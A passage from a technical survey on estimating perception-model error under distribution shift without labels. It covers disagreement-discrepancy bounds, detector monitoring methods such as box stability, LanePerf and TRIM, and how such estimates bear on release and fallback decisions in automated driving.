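The one-signal detector used earlier to compare covariate shift with label shift has a source error of 20%, and its signal fires on 60% of source patches and 42% of target patches. The best critic that uses only this signal always predicts "pedestrian". It disagrees with the detector whenever the signal doesn't fire, which happens on 40% of source patches and 58% of target patches. Adding this 18-point discrepancy to the source error gives an upper bound of 38%, before any allowance for sampling. The bound covers all four explanations of the footage considered there,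 which gave errors from 17.75% to 38%. But if every target patch contained a pedestrian and a smeared lens hid 58% of them, the error would be 58% and exceed the bound, even though the signal would still fire on 42% of target patches.

### What a release team learns from 35.7%

A bound of 35.7% means that a simple rule exists which nearly always agrees with the model in the clear city but disagrees with it on 30% of foggy patches. Without foggy labels, the team cannot rule out that this rule is closer to the truth than the model is. The model may still be wrong on far fewer than a third of foggy patches, and its true error could be 6%.

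If the company allows an error of 10%, the bound neither justifies release nor shows that the model is unfit, so the team needs labels. With 400 randomly chosen foggy patches and a true error of 6%, the 95% interval would be about ±2.3 points, which is entirely below the 10% limit.

A low bound would be more useful. If the critic achieved a discrepancy of only 1 percentage point, the bound would be 8.7%, which supports release as far as the team trusts the assumption. But with 10,000 patches from each city, the sampling term keeps the bound for this model from falling below 7.7%, even if the critic achieves no discrepancy. For an error limit of 1 in 10,000, the team would need more than about 750 million independent patches from each city just to keep the sampling term below the limit.

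### How often the bound held

In the 90 cases described above, Rosenfeld and Garg set $\delta$ to 1% and trained the critic on the logits. The bound held in all but one case (98.9%), where it failed by 0.1 points. However, it was loose, with an average distance of 15.0 points from the true error. Some target sets had as few as 68 images, and at that size the sampling term alone exceeds 18 points. Without that term, the average distance fell to 8.3 points, but the bound failed in 24% of cases.

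The bound also depends on the critic's inputs. A critic trained on all the internal features has more ways to disagree with the model. Its bound never failed, but it was off by 28.1 points on average. When the researchers kept only a small part of the features, the bound was too low for many shifts. They chose the logits partly because the bound stayed valid on the labelled benchmarks, so DIS² does not fully avoid the circularity they describe.

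The bound failed much more often for networks trained with two domain-adversarial methods, DANN and CDAN. These methods train a network to produce features from which a classifier cannot tell source images from target images. Across 60 such cases, the bound on the logits failed in 25%, by 5.3 points on average. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness from the assumption. A critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ can also be used to tell the two cities apart, by labelling an image "foggy city" whenever critic and model disagree. With equally many images from each city, this labels a share $(1+\Delta)/2$ of them correctly, or 64% for a discrepancy of 28 points. Training that prevents such separation therefore also keeps the critic's discrepancy small, whether or not the model is accurate in fog. On these networks, average confidence and ATC overestimated accuracy even more often, in 98% and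 82% of cases.

Researchers can check the assumption once they have target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg did so for shifts with at least 500 target images, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error. They could confirm the assumption in 56% of cases with all features and 26% with logits. In the remaining cases, the sampling error was too large to confirm or refute it.

They also found a rough warning sign that needs no labels. When the critic had too few features, its agreement with the model on source images rose slowly and unevenly during training. A score based on this pattern correlated with how far the bound was from the true error.

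### Older divergence bounds

DIS² descends from divergence bounds such as the one by Ben-David and colleagues, described earlier. A common choice for the distance between source and target in these bounds is the discrepancy distance, which Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, define as

$$\sup_{f_1,f_2}\big|\varepsilon_S(f_1,f_2)-\varepsilon_T(f_1,f_2)\big|,$$

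the largest change in disagreement between any two classifiers of a given type. For neural networks, nobody can search all pairs. The distance also covers pairs that have nothing to do with the deployed model, so it can be large when that model is accurate. DIS² fixes one of the two classifiers to be the deployed model and searches only for the other.

This matters when fog is easy to recognise. If a simple classifier separates foggy images from clear ones perfectly, the usual divergences reach their maximum and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it permits an error of 100%. The critic's task is harder, because it has to keep the model's answers in clear weather and reverse them in fog using a single linear boundary, and such a boundary may not exist. In an example illustrated by Rosenfeld and Garg, the divergences are at their maximum but the best linear critic reverses only about half of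 the target answers, so the error bound is about 50%.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 earlier bounds. None of these bounds had been fully computed in its original paper. Only three avoided terms that require target labels, and those three assumed covariate shift and that every target input could also occur in the source.

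The two researchers then computed four bounds on handwritten digit and chest X-ray tasks that they had built to meet both conditions, but all four came out above 100%, which made them uninformative. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the source data to set the starting point from which the bounds measure a model's complexity. The tightest bound that needed no target labels used importance weighting, with weights assumed to be exactly right and never above about 11.

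More recent theory removes other restrictions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises older bounds for assuming that each input has one fixed label, which is unrealistic when the same faint smear can be a person in one case and a bollard in another. Rosenfeld and Garg also make this assumption, but state that their analysis extends to uncertain labels. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) presents a bound that also covers changes in $p(y\mid x)$, but computing it requires labelled data.

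### Tighter bounds and critiques

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also assess one fixed classifier, but they prove guarantees instead of relying on a trained critic as DIS² does. Their tests examine unlabelled target data and then accept or reject the classifier. If a test accepts, the classifier's target error is low with high probability, and the test must accept when the input distribution has not changed. The proofs cover simple classifiers, such as those that combine a few flat boundaries, and well-behaved training distributions, but not deep networks on camera images.

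If misty images occur in both cities, the critic has to agree with the model on those from the source city and disagree on those from the target city. Mishra and Liu say this conflict makes training unstable and the critic too pessimistic. Their method, ODD, trains another classifier to tell source images from target images, and gives less weight to disagreement on target images that look like source images. This reduced the average distance to the true error from 15.3 to 11.9 points on their version of the benchmark.

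However, the tighter bound failed more often. It held in 93.4% of cases, compared with 98.9% for DIS², although both methods allowed for a failure rate of 1%. ODD also assumes that wherever the source and target distributions overlap, the model's error rate is no higher in the target than in the source. A new labelling rule for people on scooters would violate this assumption.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how DIS² trains its critic. Training cannot maximise a count of disagreements directly, so it minimises a smooth loss instead. They prove that, with three or more classes, a critic can minimise this loss perfectly and still miss the largest discrepancy. With ten classes, for example, disagreeing on images that are 1.5 times as common in the target as in the source would increase the discrepancy,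 but the loss favours agreement until they are at least 1.8 times as common. The bound is then too low and may be invalid. The problem does not arise with two classes, as in the pedestrian model.

They propose a new loss, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the critic gives to the model's answer. It found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Their claim that it is guaranteed to find the maximum, given unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, seems too strong. Suppose there are three classes and some images are 1.25 times as common in the target. The loss is lowest when $p$ is 44%, regardless of how the other 56% is divided. If the other two classes get 28% each, the critic still repeats the model's answer and misses the disagreement.

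With either loss, the bounds failed more often than $\delta$ allowed when $\delta$ was small. The 130 combinations include domain-adversarial networks, which may explain some of the failures. Marchant and colleagues also altered target images to push the true error above the bound. They conclude from these tests that the assumption behind the bound may not always hold in practice.

If developers use a loose bound as an alarm, it may also go off when a shift is harmless. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, point out that DIS² and similar methods give no guarantee against such false alarms. Their method, D3M, samples many variants of the model's last layer and records the largest disagreement between any variant and the model. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is unusually high compared with source data. D3M has guarantees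 for both harmful and harmless shifts, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, but it does not estimate or bound the error.

The same trade-off affects prediction sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled target data to bound how far the share of sets that contain the correct class can drift from its intended level. Without prior knowledge of the shift, this bound may also be loose. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* recommends that developers first state which kind of shift they assume, and audit a labelled target sample if they cannot justify that assumption.

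## Estimating perception errors in driving without labels

So far, the pedestrian model has given one answer for each image patch. A real detector takes a whole camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and the list can be empty. Most of the estimators described above average something over a model's answers, but when the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no answer to average.

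### Scoring boxes, lanes and pixels

To score a detector, developers match its boxes one-to-one with the boxes that annotators drew. They measure the overlap between two boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detector's box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a labelled box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. An unmatched box is a false detection, and an unmatched labelled object is a miss. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds.

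Lowering the confidence threshold above which a detector reports a box usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve produced by varying this threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this area over the classes and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

A lane detector returns a variable number of curves, which developers often score with F1, computed as $2PR/(P+R)$ from precision $P$ and recall $R$. Semantic segmentation instead assigns a class to every pixel, so the pixels of a missed pedestrian still get a label, such as "road". This mistake barely changes an average over pixels. If the pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels of a two-megapixel image, mislabelling all of them lowers pixel accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

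### Pedestrians without a box

Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in footage from the clear city. The detector finds 90 of them, each with a confidence of .95, and makes no false detections. In the foggy city it finds 60 out of 100, again with a confidence of .95 each and no false detections. Recall has fallen by 30 points and F1 from 95% to 75%, but the mean confidence is unchanged. Average confidence, DoC and ATC would all indicate no change in performance if applied to the detected boxes.

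Better calibration would not help estimate recall, the share of pedestrians detected. A calibrated detector's confidence estimates precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. Recall also depends on how many pedestrians were there, which the boxes do not show. A drop from 90 boxes to 60 is a warning sign that a smeared lens may be hiding pedestrians, but an emptier street with 67 pedestrians would also produce about 60 boxes at the old recall of 90%.

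Detectors evaluate more boxes than they report. For example, a detector may discard a box around a half-hidden pedestrian because its confidence is only .2, but an estimator that reads low-confidence boxes can still use it. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM*, however, that a missed object may leave no candidate box at all. Anirudh and Turaga had the same difficulty when they looked for missed pedestrians in patches outside the detector's boxes. Only about 1–5% of these patches contained an object, and the features of those that did closely resembled the background. Clustering and random sampling severely underestimated the number of misses, so they asked people about pooled patches.

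Misses are also harder to notice on the road than false detections. *Failing to Learn* (2017), which searches unlabelled driving data for missed objects, observes that test drivers easily notice false detections because the car often brakes or swerves for an object that isn't there. The best detectors of that time missed objects much more often than they made false detections.

### How far the boxes move

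Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments*, estimate mAP by disturbing the detector and measuring how far its boxes move:

1. Run the detector on an unlabelled image and record its boxes.
2. Run it again with dropout, which sets a random part of its internal features to zero. For their main vehicle detector, the best dropout rate was 15%.
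3. Match the boxes from the two runs one-to-one so that they overlap as much as possible.
4. Average the overlap over the matched pairs, then over all images. This is the box stability score.
5. Convert the score into mAP with a straight line fitted on labelled datasets, as in the regression on past shifts.

The idea is that a box supported by strong evidence stays in place when some features disappear.

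The researchers used ten public datasets to fit and test the line for vehicles. They made 50 altered sets from each dataset by drawing 250 images at a time and applying three random changes, such as to brightness, sharpness or rotation. The altered images kept their original labels. The researchers then fitted the line on the 450 sets from nine datasets, estimated mAP on the unaltered images of the tenth, and repeated this with each dataset held out in turn. For pedestrians, they used nine datasets.

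The table gives the average error in points of mAP. The fourth row uses no estimator. It is the error from guessing that each dataset's mAP equals the average of the others, calculated from the true values in the paper.

| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Distance between source and target features | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| ATC | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Guess from the other datasets | 5.0 | 5.8 |
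| Box stability | 2.3 | 3.3 |

For vehicles, ATC is barely more accurate than the guess, while box stability halves the guess's error. For pedestrians, box stability is only slightly more accurate than the other estimators, and its estimate was off by 6.3 points on a dataset where the true mAP was 11.8.

Box stability has the same weakness in the missed-pedestrian example. It matches boxes only until the shorter of the two lists runs out, so neither a missed pedestrian nor a box that vanishes under dropout directly lowers the score. If the 60 boxes in fog are as stable as the 90 in clear air, the estimated mAP stays the same. The method can work only if conditions that hide some pedestrians also make the boxes around the others less stable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between stability and mAP may fail at an mAP of 1–2%, where the detector misses too many objects. They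 also found only a weak correlation on individual images, so the score suits assessing a batch of footage better than warning about one frame.

Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, alter the image instead of the detector. They run the detector on several copies of an image with changes that leave every object in place, such as simulated weather, and average the overlap of the boxes between copies. To explain why agreement should indicate correctness, they consider an image with one object, which the detector finds in each copy with probability $p$. Two copies then give the same result with probability

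$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

The chance that two copies agree on whether a pedestrian is present is 82% whether the detector finds the pedestrian in 90% of copies or in 10%. The argument therefore requires a detector that finds the object more than half the time. The actual score avoids part of this problem by counting two copies without any boxes as complete disagreement. However, this gives an empty street the lowest possible score even when the detector correctly finds nothing. It also does not help when the detector consistently finds a parked car but keeps missing the pedestrian beside it, because the copies then contain a box and still agree.

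The score is meant for comparing two detectors on the same images. On KITTI, a set of urban driving images, the score and F1 rated the same detector higher in 95% of the cases where both showed a clear difference. That figure excludes nearly two thirds of the images on which F1 differed clearly. Excluding only a third lowered agreement to 75%.

### Boxes before and after duplicate removal

A detector normally proposes many overlapping boxes around each object. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box and removes those that overlap it. The removed boxes contain information that Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use to estimate mAP without a second run of the detector:

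1. For each final box, find the candidate boxes that overlap it and draw the smallest box that encloses them all.
2. Measure how closely the final box matches this enclosing box, as the average of their IoU and the closeness of their centres. The consistency score averages the result over the final boxes, with almost all of the weight on boxes whose confidence is below 0.5.
3. Give every candidate box a weight that rises with its confidence from about 0.2 to 1. The reliability score is the share of the total weight that belongs to final boxes with a confidence above 0.5.
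4. Convert the two scores into mAP with a linear regression fitted on labelled, altered datasets.

High reliability is a good sign, but high consistency is a bad one here, because it means the detector keeps predicting an object in the same place with low confidence.

In the missed-pedestrian example, neither score changes if the detector produces no candidate boxes for the 40 missed pedestrians. Suppose instead that it produces four candidates with a confidence of 0.2 for each of 30 missed pedestrians, and eight with a confidence of 0.9 for each of the 60 it found. If all these boxes were in one image, reliability would fall from 1 to 0.94. The method can therefore respond to a missed pedestrian only if the detector produced candidate boxes for that person.

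The researchers compared their method with box stability on the same vehicle and pedestrian datasets, using four detectors. They fitted the regression once with the earlier changes in brightness, sharpness and so on, and once with ten artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, frost and blur, at five levels of severity. The table gives the average error in points of mAP.

| Method | Vehicles, simple changes | Vehicles, corruptions | Pedestrians, simple changes | Pedestrians, corruptions |
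|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| Consistency and reliability | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Averaged over both kinds of fitting, the new method's error was 5.0 points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 6.9 and 6.2 for box stability. Much of this lead comes from fitting on the corrupted images. Yoo and colleagues argue that corruptions such as artificial fog are more realistic than the simple changes, but after learning from corrupted images, both methods gave worse mAP estimates for the test images, which were unaltered photographs from the held-out dataset.

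The average error also depended on the severity of the corruptions used to fit the regression. It was 3.6 points when the regression was fitted only on the mildest corruptions, and 12.3 points (23.3 for box stability) when it was fitted only on the most severe. A car maker would have to extrapolate in the opposite direction, from mostly clear images to dense fog.

Combining the consistency score with box stability reduced the error for vehicles from 5.7 to 5.0 points when the researchers used corruptions. The two are almost uncorrelated, so they contribute different information, unlike ATC and average confidence.

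### Lanes, traffic signs and lidar segmentation

An image without detected lanes is ambiguous because there may be no lanes to find, as in the middle of a turn, or the detector may have missed them. With no lanes in a whole batch, average confidence has nothing to average, and a default estimate of zero is wrong if the road really has no lanes. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *LanePerf*, therefore estimate F1 from the scene as well as from the detected lanes:

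1. A separate image network, already trained on a large general collection, summarises the scene, including its lighting, weather and road.
2. A small network processes the lane detector's internal features for each lane, and the results are averaged. If there are no lanes, a default vector learned in training takes their place.
3. A second small network converts the two summaries into an estimated F1 score.

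The researchers fitted these small networks on labelled source images and tested them on ten new conditions from OpenLane, a dataset of driving videos. They treated each video segment of about 200 frames as a separate test set. The estimated F1 had a mean absolute error of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for average confidence and 18.3 for ATC. The rank correlation between estimated and true F1 was 0.727, compared with 0.669 for average confidence.

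The table gives true F1 scores for six of the ten conditions, with the estimation errors in percentage points.

| Source and target | True F1, source | True F1, target | LanePerf error | Average confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential area to urban streets | 0.60 | 0.41 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Residential area to parking lots | 0.60 | 0.37 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Clear weather to rain | 0.61 | 0.47 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
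| Clear weather to fog | 0.61 | 0.63 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Day to night | 0.63 | 0.61 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Day to dawn or dusk | 0.63 | 0.56 | 11.8 | 14.5 |

The lane detector did slightly better in fog than in clear weather, so LanePerf's small estimation error in fog does not show that it would detect a failure caused by fog. The estimation error was largest in parking lots, where the detector did worst. These errors are for single segments, and an average over many segments could be more accurate if the errors do not all have the same sign.

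Traffic signs are closer to the classification tasks of the earlier sections, because a cropped image of a sign has exactly one correct class. A method from the research institute SRI International, described in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Performance of Deep Neural Networks Using Model Conformance* (2023), predicts a classifier's accuracy under shift without target labels. Its developers demonstrated it on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images, and on ONCE, a driving dataset with synchronised recordings from cameras and lidar. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and represents a scene as a cloud of points.)

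Wu and colleagues mention earlier error estimators for segmentation that typically train an extra network on the segmentation model's internal features. Tests of lidar segmentation in new conditions still commonly use labels from those conditions. For example, *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) trains models on one of two driving datasets and measures their per-class IoU on a third, recorded in a different place under different conditions.

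### Predicting misses frame by frame

A moving car also needs a form of failure prediction that can flag when its detector is missing something. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) uses the detector's internal features to predict when a frame's mAP falls below a critical threshold. Their follow-up, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), predicts mAP over a sliding window of frames, because judging each frame separately can cause false alarms.

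Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, predict misses instead of mAP, since averaging over classes can hide a single missed object. They run a fixed detector on labelled images, mark every image in which it missed at least one object, and train a small network to recognise these images from features at four depths of the detector. They test the network with two detectors, measuring its AUC for detecting images with a miss, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.91 and 0.84 on KITTI, and 0.80 and 0.72 on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset. The training and test images came from the same dataset each time, so these results do not show how the network performs in new conditions.

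Yatbaz and colleagues built a similar monitor, TRIM, for a lidar detector. It summarises the detector's internal features in each frame with simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum, and examines four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. It is meant to recognise frames in which the detector missed a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector had such a miss in 918 of the 6,019 test frames.

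| Monitor | AUC | False alarms when it catches 95% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
| Features from one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| Features from four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

Confidence did worse than guessing. The researchers suggest this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence among the detected ones. The best monitor is still far from usable as an alarm. At a setting that catches 95% of the frames with a miss, it would flag 79% of all frames, and only 18% of its alarms would be correct. Like LFA, it was trained and tested on the same dataset, though on different scenes.

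In principle, developers can convert these alarms into an error rate in the same way as they recover class frequencies under label shift. At its standard setting, the best version of TRIM flags 66% of frames with a miss and 37% of the others. If it flags 50% of foggy frames, the estimated share of frames with a miss is

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.37}{0.66 - 0.37} \approx 45\%,$$

about three times the 15% in the original test set. But this assumes that fog changes neither of the two rates. If fog makes the monitor flag 47% of the frames without a miss, it will also flag 50% of all frames when the share with a miss is still 15%.

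### Checks over time, between sensors and against maps

Other evidence, such as neighbouring frames, can reveal a pedestrian whom the detector missed in the current image. If the detector finds a person in frames 1–4 and 6–9, the person was almost certainly there in frame 5. Developers can count such gaps without labels, but the count leaves out pedestrians whom the detector misses in every frame. If fog makes the detector miss 40 of 100 pedestrians the whole time, the count includes none of those 40.

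A second sensor can help estimate a camera's recall when the true number of pedestrians is unknown. Suppose there are 100 people in fog, and the camera finds 60 of them while lidar finds 70. If the two sensors miss people independently and make no false detections, the camera will find about 42 of the 70 people lidar found, which gives the correct recall of 60%. But if fog tends to hide the same distant people from both sensors, the camera might find 56 of the 70, and its estimated recall would be 80% although its true recall is still 60%.

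Real sensors also make false detections, which adds unknowns. For a given place in the scene, two sensors can produce four patterns of yes and no. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: how often a pedestrian is present, and a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each sensor. A third independent source gives seven numbers for seven unknowns. In general this is enough to estimate the rates, but it leaves no spare numbers to test whether the sources are independent.

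This approach comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) applies it to the warnings of lane keeping systems in production cars, and states that nobody had applied it to the output of a production driving system before. The paper also cites extensions that allow for dependent errors. Camera and lidar errors are likely to have some dependence in fog, which affects both sensors. Yatbaz and colleagues object that installing extra sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost.

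A map can provide labels for things that do not move. If a car passes 100 mapped traffic signs in fog and its detector finds 60, recall for signs is 60%, provided the map is up to date and the signs were in view. LLAMAS, one of the lane datasets that Wu and colleagues discuss, has lane markings that were labelled automatically using maps. Maps do not contain pedestrians, though, and a detector's recall for large, reflective signs may be a poor guide to its recall for people in dark coats.

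### How close the tests come to fog, glare and night

The box stability study and the consistency and reliability study used the same 14 public datasets, five of them for both vehicles and pedestrians. The detector was trained on one dataset in each task, so nine vehicle datasets and eight pedestrian datasets were new to it. One dataset, ExDark, contains photographs taken in low light. Estimates from box stability were off by 1.5 points for vehicles and 0.7 for pedestrians on ExDark, which is encouraging for night driving, but this is a single dataset. Neither study has a test set of real fog. The second study used only artificial fog, in the images used to fit the regression.

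LanePerf was tested on real fog and night scenes, but neither worsened the lane detector's performance much. No test isolates glare, although some of the OpenLane videos from dawn and dusk may contain it. Wu and colleagues planned to test across several datasets but dropped the plan because annotators had marked lanes in different styles. Their ten conditions therefore all come from one dataset, which is a weaker test than moving to a new city with a new camera.

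### Errors that mAP does not distinguish

An accurate estimate of mAP may still be a poor guide to safety. Suppose one detector finds every pedestrian, with no false detections, but places each box loosely, with an IoU of 0.72. Its boxes count as correct at five of the ten IoU thresholds, so its mAP is 50%. Another detector places its boxes perfectly but finds only half of the pedestrians. Its average precision is about 50% at every threshold, so its mAP is also about 50%. Despite the similar scores, only the first detector could let a car brake for every pedestrian.

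Distance and timing make no difference to mAP either. Missing a person 15 metres ahead in the car's lane counts the same as missing one 80 metres away on the pavement. Ten misses spread over ten pedestrians count the same as ten consecutive misses of one pedestrian, but at 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the car travels 14 metres during the ten consecutive misses. TRIM counts only misses in the area ahead, which is closer to what matters for braking. However, its labels do not distinguish a person the detector missed completely from one whose box was more than three metres out of place. None of the studies of these estimators compares the estimates with braking errors or crashes.

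## Using estimates to decide on release, warning and fallback

A car maker could use an error estimate to decide whether to start service in the foggy city, to choose which footage people should label, or to warn a driver that the system is failing. These decisions differ greatly in how much time is available and how much harm a wrong estimate would do.

| Decision | Time available | What the estimate must provide | Result of a wrong estimate |
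|---|---|---|---|
| Start service in a new area | weeks | an error rate to compare with a limit | an unsafe launch or a needless delay |
| Choose footage to label | days | a ranking of batches | wasted labels |
| Warn the driver or slow the car | seconds | a yes or no about this moment | a crash, or alarms that drivers ignore |

### Starting service and choosing what to label

To decide on a launch, the company compares the estimated error with a limit. Because the common estimators usually overestimate accuracy, a high estimated error is more informative than a low one. Suppose the company is considering 100 combinations of city and weather, and the detector is good enough for 70 of them. The estimated error is below the limit for 90% of the suitable combinations and 40% of the unsuitable ones. The company would then approve 63 suitable combinations and 12 unsuitable ones, so 16% of its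 approvals would be wrong. Of the 25 it would reject, 18 are unsuitable.

The company could set those 25 aside and check the other 75 with labels. At 400 labels each, this takes 30,000 labels instead of 40,000, but it postpones seven suitable launches. The company doesn't know the 90% and 40% rates for conditions it has never labelled, so it can't work out how many of the approvals are wrong and has to check all of them.

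The same estimator can help to choose the labels. Suppose the company has 100,000 foggy patches and flags the 10,000 with the lowest confidence. It labels 500 random flagged patches and finds 150 errors, then labels 500 of the others and finds 10. Since a tenth of all patches are flagged, the estimated error is

$$0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 4.8\%.$$

The 95% interval is ±1.2 percentage points, slightly narrower than the ±1.3 that 1,000 randomly chosen patches would have given. The larger benefit is that the developers now have 160 mistakes to study and train on, compared with about 48 in a random sample. If the flagged patches had turned out no worse than the rest, the estimate would still have been valid, with an interval of ±1.7 points. A poor ranking therefore does little harm, as long as the company also labels some unflagged patches. The unflagged patches contain about 1,800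 of the 4,800 mistakes, all made with fairly high confidence.

Developers should also estimate the error separately for each condition in which the car could refuse to drive. Suppose fog accounts for 5% of driving in the second city, and the detector errs on 40% of patches in fog and 4.2% otherwise. The overall error is 6%, which is within a 10% limit. With separate figures, the company could exclude fog from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it intends the system to drive. The car would then have to recognise fog quickly enough to slow down or hand over control.

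### Why a batch estimate comes too late

At 30 frames a second, a camera needs 33 seconds to record 1,000 frames. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 1 km in that time.

An estimator that averages over the last 1,000 frames reacts slowly to fog, although it doesn't have to wait for a full batch of foggy frames. Suppose the model's confidence drops from .95 to .60 at the edge of a fog bank. Three seconds later, foggy frames make up 9% of the window, and the average has fallen by only 3 points. An alarm set to sound at a 10-point fall would sound after 9.5 seconds, when the car is 286 metres into the fog.

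A system that estimates error over a window of 30 frames would react within a second. But the 95% interval around an error rate of 10% would be about ±11 points even if the frames were independent, and consecutive frames are not. Monitors that check each frame for missed objects avoid the delay, but one of them, the lidar monitor TRIM, raised too many false alarms to be useful.

The driver needs time as well. Suppose a driver takes three seconds to notice an alert, look up and brake, and the car then slows by 5 metres per second every second. From a speed $v$ in metres per second, it stops after

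$$3v + \frac{v^2}{10}$$

metres, which is 180 metres at 108 km/h. If a stationary car becomes visible at 100 metres, an alert at that moment comes too late. At 72 km/h the stopping distance is exactly 100 metres. The safer fallback is therefore to recognise the fog itself and slow down, before the detector has missed anything.

Batch estimators can support a slower fallback. If 100 driverless taxis in one district each send ten frames, the operator receives 1,000 frames in a fraction of a second. The ten frames from each car are nearly identical, so the batch provides closer to 100 independent observations, but that may be enough to justify pausing service in the district. The estimate would still depend on the same assumptions about fog.

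### How many alarms are true

Suppose a warning system detects 95% of the minutes in which poor visibility degrades the cameras, and has a 1% chance of a false alarm in every other minute. If degradation occurs in 1 minute of 1,000, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

The driver gets 11 alarms in 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) of driving, and ten of them are false. For half of the alarms to be true, the system could give only one false alarm about every 17.5 hours.

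The share of alarms that are true depends strongly on how common the degraded condition is. In a foggy month in which 1 minute in 20 is degraded, 83% of the alarms from the same system would be true. A company that tested its alarm in such a month would greatly overestimate how often the alarms drivers get in summer are true.

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but the system then misses more real degradation. They could instead wait for a second alarm in the next minute. This would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% if false alarms were independent, but low sun that causes one is also likely to cause the next. The car would also travel another 1.8 km in that minute. Developers could also make the alert less intrusive, but drivers might then overlook a true one.

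Developers need labels to measure the detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system detects at least 95% of degraded minutes, they need 59 independent degraded minutes, and the system must detect all of them. If 1 minute in 1,000 is degraded, collecting 59 takes about 980 hours of random driving, and someone has to identify which minutes were degraded.

### Label blindness

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would cost least to build from unlabelled driving video. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that detectors built without labels must fail under certain conditions, which they call label blindness. They use the narrow definition of out-of-distribution, which covers inputs from classes absent in training but not familiar classes in new conditions, such as a pedestrian in fog.

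The detectors they study learn from a surrogate task that requires no human labels. In one version, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same photograph. In another, it learns to recognise how far a photograph has been turned. The detector then flags inputs whose internal features lie far from those of the training images. The proof concerns the information that these features contain:

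1. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. For a photograph of a face, these could be the person's identity and expression.
2. The surrogate task depends only on $x_1$. Identity alone may be enough to match two copies of the same face.
3. Ideal training keeps only what the task needs, so the features $z$ contain no information about $x_2$. In symbols, $I(x_2;z)=0$, where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.
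4. If the classes are expressions, they depend only on $x_2$. The features then contain no information about the class, and the detector cannot distinguish a new expression from a familiar one.

Selecting the training images by class doesn't help. If developers train only on smiling faces, the mix of identities stays the same, because identity and expression are independent.

Real features usually contain some information about the class. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to this case. For two equally common classes, it limits the error rate $e$ by

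$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e) \ge 1 - I.$$

With no information, $e$ is 50%. With 0.1 bits, it is still at least 32%.

To test for the problem, they held out a random quarter of the classes in a dataset, trained on the rest, and measured how well each detector recognised images from the held-out classes. Familiar and unfamiliar images came from the same collection, so they looked alike in most respects. The table gives the AUC for one variant of each detector. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

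| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Matching altered copies | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Recognising rotation | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reconstructing masked parts of an image | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Network pretrained on captioned pictures | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Most detectors that used no labels performed close to chance. The network pretrained on captions did well on cars and dishes, apparently because its captions often named them. Captions were less useful for expressions, since a picture labelled "angry" might show a fist. Even the classifier trained with labels would make a poor alarm, because at a threshold where it classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 81% to 89% of the other.

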